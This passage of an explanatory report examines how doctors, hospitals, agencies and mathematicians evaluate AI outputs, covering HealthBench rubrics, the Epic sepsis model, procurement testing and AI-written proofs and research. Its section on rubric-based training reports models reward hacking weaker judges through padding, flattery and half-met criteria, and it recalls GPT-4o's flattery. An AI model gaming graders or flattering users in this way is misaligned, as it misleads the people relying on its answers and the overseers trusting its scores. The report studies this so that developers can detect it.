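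Doctors also have to agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the items. They marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could have come from chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

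Unlike the three psychiatrists, these doctors were about equally strict. Which doctor marked an item explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The doctors disagreed on 28% of items when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, but on only 13% when the medicine itself was uncertain or when nothing was. Fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement more than more experienced doctors would, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest may come from individual doctors being inconsistent, but no doctor marked the same item twice, so this wasn't measured.

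GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, so it is a fair substitute for one more doctor. Its F1 score was 0.71, while the scores between doctors ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. But the comparison covered only 34 general criteria, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to a hospital. It did not cover the thousands of criteria that doctors wrote for single conversations.

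### When doctors stop improving the answers

OpenAI also had doctors answer the HealthBench questions. The Decoder reports that doctors working alone scored lowest, while those who edited answers from the September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newest models outscored the doctors.

This could mean that the models had surpassed doctors at the task, or that the score no longer measured what doctors add. According to The Decoder, OpenAI itself cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. A doctor who replies in three sentences, as she would to a colleague, loses points for every fact on the scoring list that she leaves out.

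OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a direct comparison that helps to separate the two explanations. Doctors wrote answers with unlimited time and web access but no AI, and a separate panel of doctors compared these with models' answers, 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, above the doctors on accuracy, communication and the other criteria, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This makes it less likely that the rubric alone explains the models' lead. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew who had written each answer, or how often its members agreed.

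### Successors to HealthBench

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on questions doctors ask at work. According to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system, OpenAI selected the 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. Doctors again supplied a baseline, this time in their own specialty. TechTarget quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4, running in the company's product for clinicians, outperformed the doctors and every other model tested.

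The new test also charges for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters in the answer − 2,000)

where c is a fixed charge per character. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,400 characters and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 3,100, so KMed-31B paid more than twice the penalty. This discourages padding. It also means that a useful warning the doctors forgot to list now costs points, whereas before it was merely worth nothing.

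*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects what happens to patients, checked the test's 1,135 criteria against medical guidelines. An AI model did most of the checking, and people verified its work. Of the 985 criteria that were clinical, guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. A doctor who departs from a guideline isn't always wrong, but a model that followed the guidelines would lose points on those 28.

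Faults in the scoring program can matter as much. According to *MDIA*, 115 of the 525 cases include a follow-up message from the user, but the reference program sends the model only the last message, so the rubric covers information the model never received. *MDIA* also notes that a company that sells models has a conflict of interest when it issues the test.

Other groups add up the points differently. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error. That rule would cut the reassuring warfarin page's score from 60% to zero, and the short answer would score higher. *ClinConsensus* uses 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. A buyer who reads only the final percentage can't tell which of these rules produced it.

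### How experts enter a release in 2026

OpenAI's network of more than 260 doctors has reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, and OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics. After release, monitors check live chats for factual problems. The share of health answers with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months, but that figure is little help in estimating how many wrong answers remain without the starting rate or the monitors' own error rate.

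Doctors also try products in their own work. Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors test it in 6,924 conversations, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. They may well have missed some bad answers, since people tend to ask about things they don't already know. If they caught only half, the true failure rate is 0.8% rather than 0.4%.

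Doctors influence training as well as testing. In a post about its healthcare products, OpenAI says that doctors' feedback "directly informed model training". This probably improves the models, but it makes the later tests less independent. If the doctors in the network like answers that end by recommending an appointment, the model will learn to add that ending, and the same doctors will then rate its answers more highly in testing.

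None of these posts specifies a result that would have stopped a release. The 2025 account is more candid on this point, describing a case the evaluators couldn't settle. The scores favoured the update, the testers couldn't put their doubts into numbers, and OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh the scores against those doubts.

### Tuning a model to the rubric

OpenAI published HealthBench's criteria, so other developers can train on them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of HealthBench's conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts from the doctors' criteria, adapts them during training, and keeps the hardest conversations for the test. Holding some conversations back prevents a model from memorising their answers. But the same group of doctors wrote the criteria for both the training and test conversations,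 so a model can still learn what they usually reward.

The best evidence that this is a problem comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026). The researchers, at Scale AI, trained a small model on medical and science questions using AI-generated rubrics. One model judge applied the rubrics during training, and three stronger ones checked its verdicts. The table shows how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three stronger judges.

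| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judge often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a criterion. On the warfarin question, for example, it might accept an answer that mentions bleeding when the criterion also requires a clotting test. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, so a developer can avoid much of this problem by paying for a stronger judge.

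Training a medical model under a stronger judge still lowered its overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained model with the version from before training. The three checking judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

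This is probably because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% rewarded it for being verifiably correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer needs is far easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. HealthBench's doctors put more weight on correctness and omissions, about 22%, but the researchers found the same pattern when they used those rubrics to compare the two versions.

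All the judges in this experiment were AI models, and the researchers trained each version only once. Judges asked to rate conciseness may also mark long answers down on other criteria. But model judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter, untrained version is hard to attribute to that bias.

Other results are more favourable to rubrics. In the same experiment, the model trained under the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training on HealthBench, whose criteria it had never seen. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on rubrics cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and using doctors' own rubrics as the reward cut it to 425. So rubrics don't have to produce padding, although *Health-SCORE* warns that short answers can involve shortcuts too. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that rubrics written with the help of reference answers consistently produced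 better models than rubrics written without them, which suggests that the expertise reaches the model. However, that comparison measured the models on HealthBench, which is itself a set of rubrics.

Developers can check during training whether a model is being tuned to its judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a second, stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the second judge's don't, the model is learning to exploit the training judge. This check won't catch a weakness that both judges share. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the typical tricks, so training with a rubric could bring back the flattery that thumbs-up clicks encouraged in GPT-4o.

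On this evidence, an expert rubric helps most with mistakes its writers foresaw, provided a capable judge applies it. For other mistakes, it shifts the difficulty from the person grading the answers to the person writing the rubric, who has to anticipate them. GPT-4o's flattery was one of these unforeseen mistakes, and the people who first sensed it were talking to the model without a checklist. A developer therefore still needs some experts who read the finished model's answers without the rubric, and whose opinions weren't used to train it. A pharmacist doing this might notice that the model now recommends a clotting test with every drug, even those that don't affect clotting, because no rubric ever deducted a point for it.

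## How hospitals, public bodies and firms choose what to buy

A buyer, like a developer, could have a pharmacist read a product's answers before signing the contract. Surveys show how often buyers run such tests, and audits after the purchase show what a test would have found. Both are indirect evidence of a buyer's ability to judge, because a hospital that reports a test may have run it badly, and one that bought a poor product may have had no better option.

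The most complete evidence is about American hospitals and predictive AI, which is software that uses a patient's electronic records to calculate a risk, such as the chance of readmission within a month. These scores are easier to check than a page of advice about warfarin, because the hospital soon learns whether the patient came back. Hospitals that don't check these scores probably don't check outputs that are harder to assess.

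### What hospitals report about testing

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* article, Nong and colleagues analysed hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey for 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Only 61% of those using them had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias, such as more false alarms for patients of one race.

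*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal report by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), covers the next year's survey. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and that 82% of those hospitals had tested at least a few models for accuracy. The table shows how many had tested all or most of their models.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
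|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Market-leading records system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Any other records system | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a larger organisation matters more than a hospital's own size. Independent hospitals tested about as often as in 2023, while hospitals in systems tested more, so the gap in accuracy testing grew from 22 points to 35. Nong's team also found more testing at hospitals with high profit margins and at those that had built their own models. A hospital that can build a model can probably test one, so this fits the idea that a lack of expertise limits testing, but differences in money would produce much the same pattern. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't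 always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team suggested for the lack of testing, including cost, limited technical capacity, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it.

The survey is weak evidence of how well hospitals judge models. It covers what share of models someone has evaluated on local data, but not whether that happened before the purchase, how many patients the test included, or whether the hospital ever rejected a model because of the results. Only about half of the hospitals replied, typically through their chief information officer. Of those who responded, 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias.

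The survey also counts hospitals rather than decisions. For-profit hospitals appear to be the most careful buyers, with 83% testing most models for accuracy and 83% testing most for bias. In 2023 both figures were 85%. The match between the two figures in both years suggests that a few large chains gave one answer for all their hospitals. If so, these figures reflect the practices of a handful of companies.

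Many hospitals may never have compared rival models. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% had models from the company that supplies their records system. A hospital chooses that system for charting, ordering and billing, and may then switch on the sepsis alert that comes with it.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. Their analysis covers use and suppliers but not testing. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting notes from a recording of the consultation. The doctor who signs such a note was in the room and can correct it. But a third of hospitals also used AI to summarise a patient's chart for the next nurse, who can find an omission only by reading the chart, and 32% had a chatbot for patients,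 who mostly can't check the answers.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

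In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) when set to alert at a score of 6 or more. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and only about 12% of those involved sepsis.

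Even a correct alert adds nothing if the doctor has already started treatment. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient it might have helped. In the study, those 183 were 7% of all sepsis cases, including those that clinicians treated promptly. MedCity News (2021) misreported the figure as 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed. The model's share of the missed cases must have been higher.

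Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes its statement that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning each hospital should do first. Epic added that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That point is fair, and whether 38 alerts per patient is too many depends on what a nurse has to do about each one. The threshold is a poor defence, though, because the researchers' choice was within Epic's recommended range and a higher one would have missed more than 67% of cases. A different threshold also would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

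Epic's figures and Michigan's seem to differ mainly because they measured different things. In the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model's good score could have come partly from the doctors' own suspicions. Buyers could not tell this from the figure of 0.83.

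### Which claims held up elsewhere

Michigan might have been an unlucky site, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside tests of several Epic models, and its results can be compared with the company's own.

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
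| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for predicting which patients would get worse was almost exactly right, but its figure for missed appointments was far too high, so a buyer can't correct for optimism by taking a fixed amount off every claim. The end-of-life comparison may be unfair to Epic because two of the three outside tests covered only cancer patients, who are probably harder to tell apart since most are seriously ill. The third test, on older adults in general, gave 0.82.

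Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had just installed the new version.

| Health system | AUC | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
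|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own AUC figures (0.83 to 0.86) were about right. But the AUC alone would still mislead a buyer. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer among its patients.

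The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore these patients' scores, so the researchers excluded them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model detects 60% of the other 70%, it warns of only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Poor results for the original had been public for four years, though some organisations may have had good reasons to keep it, such as the work of retraining the model and changing the alerts.

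### What a hospital could have measured first

A hospital could have tested the original model on far fewer stays than Michigan's 38,000. By a standard approximation, a sample of 750 stays, about 50 of them with sepsis, would estimate the AUC with a standard error of about 0.04. A model with a true AUC of 0.63 would usually score between 0.55 and 0.71, below the 0.76 at the bottom of Epic's range. Michigan admits 750 patients in about six days, while a small hospital with five admissions a day would need five months.

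Measuring the right thing is harder. The hospital would have had to use a definition of sepsis that its own doctors accept, count only the scores given before a doctor acted, and count the alerts for each extra patient found, at the threshold its nurses would use.

The model should also run silently during the test, with its scores hidden from ward staff. Otherwise an alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which then count as signs of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study, where the alerts were live, but consider it small because sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived. A hospital that has trained the model on its own past patients should test it on later ones.

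A large hospital could have done all of this, because its doctors can recognise sepsis, the outcome is known within days, and the arithmetic is routine. It is therefore more likely that hospitals did not check this product than that they could not judge it. A buyer of AI advice on a ten-year staffing plan would lack all three advantages.

### Government buyers

Federal rules require American agencies to test AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, instructed agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI. According to an OECD summary (2026), the memorandum's aims include tracking how well AI performs, avoiding dependence on one vendor and involving officials from different departments in the purchase.

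A companion memorandum sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that affect health, safety or access to government services. Federal Budget IQ's *White House shifts AI policy direction* explains that agencies must test these systems and assess their impact before using them, and must publish any waivers. According to the National Law Review, agencies must also stop or pause any that don't meet the minimum requirements.

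An agency may test a system before using it but after buying it. By the time it discovers that the system fails, it may have turned away the other bidders and spent much of the money. It then has a reason to judge the result good enough, unless the contract lets it withdraw cheaply.

The rules also assume that agencies have people who can do the testing. Some officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that they had difficulty getting access to technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate what contractors proposed (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* adds that agencies struggled to decide how to test AI before and after awarding a contract, and that their standard contract language was often outdated or too vague for evaluating performance.

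GAO reviewed 13 purchases at four agencies, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. That sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and an official who can't find a data scientist may still choose a good product. The agencies also didn't regularly collect and share what they had learned from earlier purchases, so an agency that found a product inadequate might never warn the next agency considering it.

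These officials need a subject expert as well as a data scientist. To test a system that analyses veterans' benefit claims, the data scientist can run the comparison and calculate the error rates, but an experienced claims examiner has to know how each claim should have been decided. The agency probably already employs one, and the purchasing team can ask her to decide 200 old claims before any vendor's system processes them.

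### Trials on the buyer's own cases

The examiner's 200 claims and the clinic's answer key for 300 drug questions could each be used for a trial. Such a trial is the most direct substitute for judging a vendor's work by eye, since it needs an expert only once and anyone can count the matches afterwards.

A trial of this size reveals common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a product gives no dangerous answer to any of the 300 questions. Its true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a product with that rate would pass such a trial about 5% of the time:

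0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If the clinic's staff ask 50 questions a day, a 1% rate means a dangerous answer every other day. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 questions without a failure. It could learn more from the 300 questions by choosing ones where a mistake is both likely and harmful, such as those about warfarin, but the result would no longer estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

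### Paying for results

A buyer can try to avoid judging the product by paying only for good results. The payment then has to depend on something both sides can count, and the vendor will work towards whatever is counted.

If Michigan had paid the vendor $1,000 for every sepsis case the original model flagged, the vendor would have earned $843,000 for the 843 cases flagged at a threshold of 6. It could have collected $2,552,000 for a useless product by lowering the threshold until every patient triggered an alert. Charging the vendor $100 for each false alarm would remove that incentive. The vendor would then earn about $230,000 at a threshold of 6 and lose over $1 million by flagging everyone.

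The charge works only if the amount is right. At $10 per false alarm, flagging every patient would again be the most profitable choice, with a payment of about $2.2 million. To set the amount, the hospital needs a clinician to judge how many false alarms one early warning is worth. Someone must also decide which patients had sepsis. If the contract used billing codes for this, the payment would depend on the same doubtful measure that had made the model look good.

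Firms face similar problems with simpler products. A retailer might pay for each customer complaint that an AI system closes without help from staff, but a complaint also closes when the customer gives up and shops elsewhere. The retailer could instead pay only if the customer doesn't write again and buys something within three months. That result is harder to fake, but the vendor then bears the risk of a bad sales season and will charge more to cover it. For a credence good like the warfarin answer, there may be no result to pay for.

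### Asking other buyers

Another hospital's experience is easy to obtain, and it is useful if that hospital ran a proper test on similar patients. It can be hard to tell whether the patients are similar enough. Patel and colleagues' review includes results from one network of nine hospitals, where the original sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. A manager at the best site could have honestly recommended the model to a colleague at the worst, where it did little better than chance. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A buyer could have asked about those differences only after somebody had discovered that they mattered.

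Alert thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals either. With the second version, Emory could catch 60% of its cases by alerting at a score of 37. Michigan had to lower the threshold to 14 to catch the same share, so it would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

Many references come from buyers who never tested the product. More than half of the independent hospitals in the 2024 survey had not tested most of their models for accuracy, or didn't know whether anyone had. They can offer only an impression, perhaps based on how few complaints they have had. A long list of customers is even weaker evidence if later buyers signed because earlier ones had. Hundreds of hospitals used the original sepsis model, but that number mainly reflected how many had bought Epic's records system. Buyers would learn more by asking a referee how many cases the hospital checked and who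 decided the right answers.

### Certificates and outside audits

The Michigan researchers in effect did a certifier's work on the sepsis model, and without them other hospitals might have relied on Epic's figures for longer. But their paper appeared in 2021, about three years after the model's release, and the test of the second version at four health systems took until 2026. A company that sells a chatbot may replace the model behind it several times in that time, so buyers can learn little about the current model from a certificate issued for last year's.

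A certificate may also cover something other than competence. An auditor can confirm that an agency tested its system, assessed the impact and published its waivers, and still not know whether the system's answers are right. The audit is still useful because a vendor or agency that must keep records of its tests is more likely to run them. But a buyer who wants to know whether the advice on warfarin is safe needs to see the error rate and the cases it is based on.

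Who pays the auditor also matters. If vendors choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who fails many products may lose business to a more lenient one. Having buyers pay removes that pressure, but each clinic would rather wait for another to pay. Clinics could share the cost through a public body or an association of hospitals.

The buyer must then judge the auditor. The sepsis dispute shows how hard this can be for a layperson, who would have seen a figure of 0.83 from the company that built the model and 0.63 from a university. Both came from real patients, and choosing between them on the merits required understanding why billing codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. The buyer could still have asked simpler questions, such as who had picked the test sites and whether those patients' records had been used to train the model. The answers would have given her reason to prefer the university's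 figure, though not to be sure of it.

Buyers could also work together to test the certifier. They would submit several models whose accuracy they had already measured, including a poor one such as the original sepsis model, and see which ones it certified.

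## Research, mathematics and philosophy: when experts may not recognise good work

Buyers can test a certifier on good and bad models only if somebody has already measured how good those models are. For work such as a new theorem, a research project or a moral theory, that measurement may not exist, and the experts who would have to make it may miss good work or admire bad work. How often they make these mistakes probably depends on how much easier the work is to check than to produce.

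Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody can recover them from the product in any reasonable time. But in chess, confirming that a move is the best one means ruling out all the others, which is about as hard as finding it. Most mathematical proofs are far easier to check than to find, while good philosophy may be about as hard to recognise as to produce. Empirical research lies somewhere in between.

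### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions, and nobody has to trust the author. An author who leaves a gap has to mark it with the word "sorry". When OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no such gaps. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that its AI model produced the arguments and its staff helped to write them up and formalise them. The company takes responsibility for their correctness.

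But the computer checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the title. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, a one-line proof would pass the check, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. TheZvi makes this caveat about the August results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, but adds that they looked good so far. Comparing a statement and its definitions with the intended claim usually takes much less time than checking a long proof, but it still requires someone who knows the field.

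Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician who runs the list replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful but a different ability from solving open problems, as OpenAI had advertised.

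### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the others, an expert has to read the argument. OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review".

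A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Infobae's late-November report still mentions only three withdrawals.

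Three manuscripts out of 722 is 0.4%, but that figure doesn't estimate the error rate, because nobody has said how many of the other 719 an expert has read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant and found only one that was formally verified. His standard of what matters was evidently higher than OpenAI's, and no proof checker can determine which standard is right.

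Some experts also judged the manuscripts by their appearance. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

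The laypeople in earlier experiments accepted wrong answers that looked good, while these mathematicians say they reject papers that look bad, whether or not the mathematics is right. With human authors this is a sensible way to save time, because someone who can't explain a proof often doesn't have one. It works less well for an AI model that may reason better than it writes. A Lean proof could keep a correct but unreadable manuscript from being rejected, but it wouldn't help a reader who wants to understand the idea and use it elsewhere.

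Someone choosing a model for mathematical research could count its Lean-checked proofs. Those proofs would be correct, but many could be of easy theorems, so experts would still have to decide which theorems are worth counting. The chooser also needs to know about the model's failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If two models solve the same 300 problems, but one tried 600 and the other 4,000, the first is much more dependable on the next problem of that kind.

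### Research that no program can check

In empirical research, a computer can confirm that the code runs but not that the experiment answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used what they call a shadow evaluation. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, and gave an AI agent the central question of each without the findings. The agent wrote its own paper on each question. The original authors, who knew the question best, then graded it as conference reviewers would.

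One question was whether developers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran in open-source software called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and more money for experiments.

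The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
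| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

The reviewers thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the reviewers' own early ones. But the agents dropped their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and never returned to them. On the alarm question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". On the traits question, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it. The reviewer thought this might be circular. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

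The agents could also consult AI reviewers. One was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An outside reviewing tool, the most lenient of those available, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

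Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might be able to tell good research from bad even when AI agents can't produce good research. But as they acknowledge, both papers reviewed deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To test the suggestion, someone would also have to give the same reviewer strong papers.

### How far two rejections can be trusted

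Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way. One said that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That objection is fair if the agent failed to answer the question, but not if it gave a good answer of a different kind. Four of the original papers' authors also co-authored the evaluation, and its core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon.

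Still, the main complaints don't depend on taste. Anyone can see that a test used artificial data, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. When the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, most of the same faults appeared, although that agent found a real dataset to work with. The team plans to test newer models on more papers.

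Ordinary peer review would have been blind, but it is erratic. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees judge the same papers. They disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. Together these figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that accepted a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5%, so

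kappa ≈ 1 − 0.25 / 0.375 ≈ 0.33

If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, an AI developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce the acceptance without mentioning the other 19.

Shadow evaluations avoid that problem, but they would be an expensive way to choose between two models. By the earlier calculation, detecting that experts prefer one model's work 65% of the time takes about 85 comparisons. Running two agents per question at $3,000 each could cost $510,000. The organiser would also need 85 research teams willing to hand over an unpublished question and spend days on reviews.

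### Whether people recognise good philosophy

Kirgis's reviewers could at least point to a faulty experiment. Wei Dai, who describes himself as self-taught in AI and philosophy, argues that philosophy lacks even that feedback. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to early image generators' difficulty with hands, which they often drew with six fingers. Developers could expect to fix the hands eventually, because anyone can spot a bad hand and photograph more good ones. With philosophy, good examples are scarce and slow to produce, nobody has spelled out the principles of doing it well, and people can't easily tell whether a model is improving.

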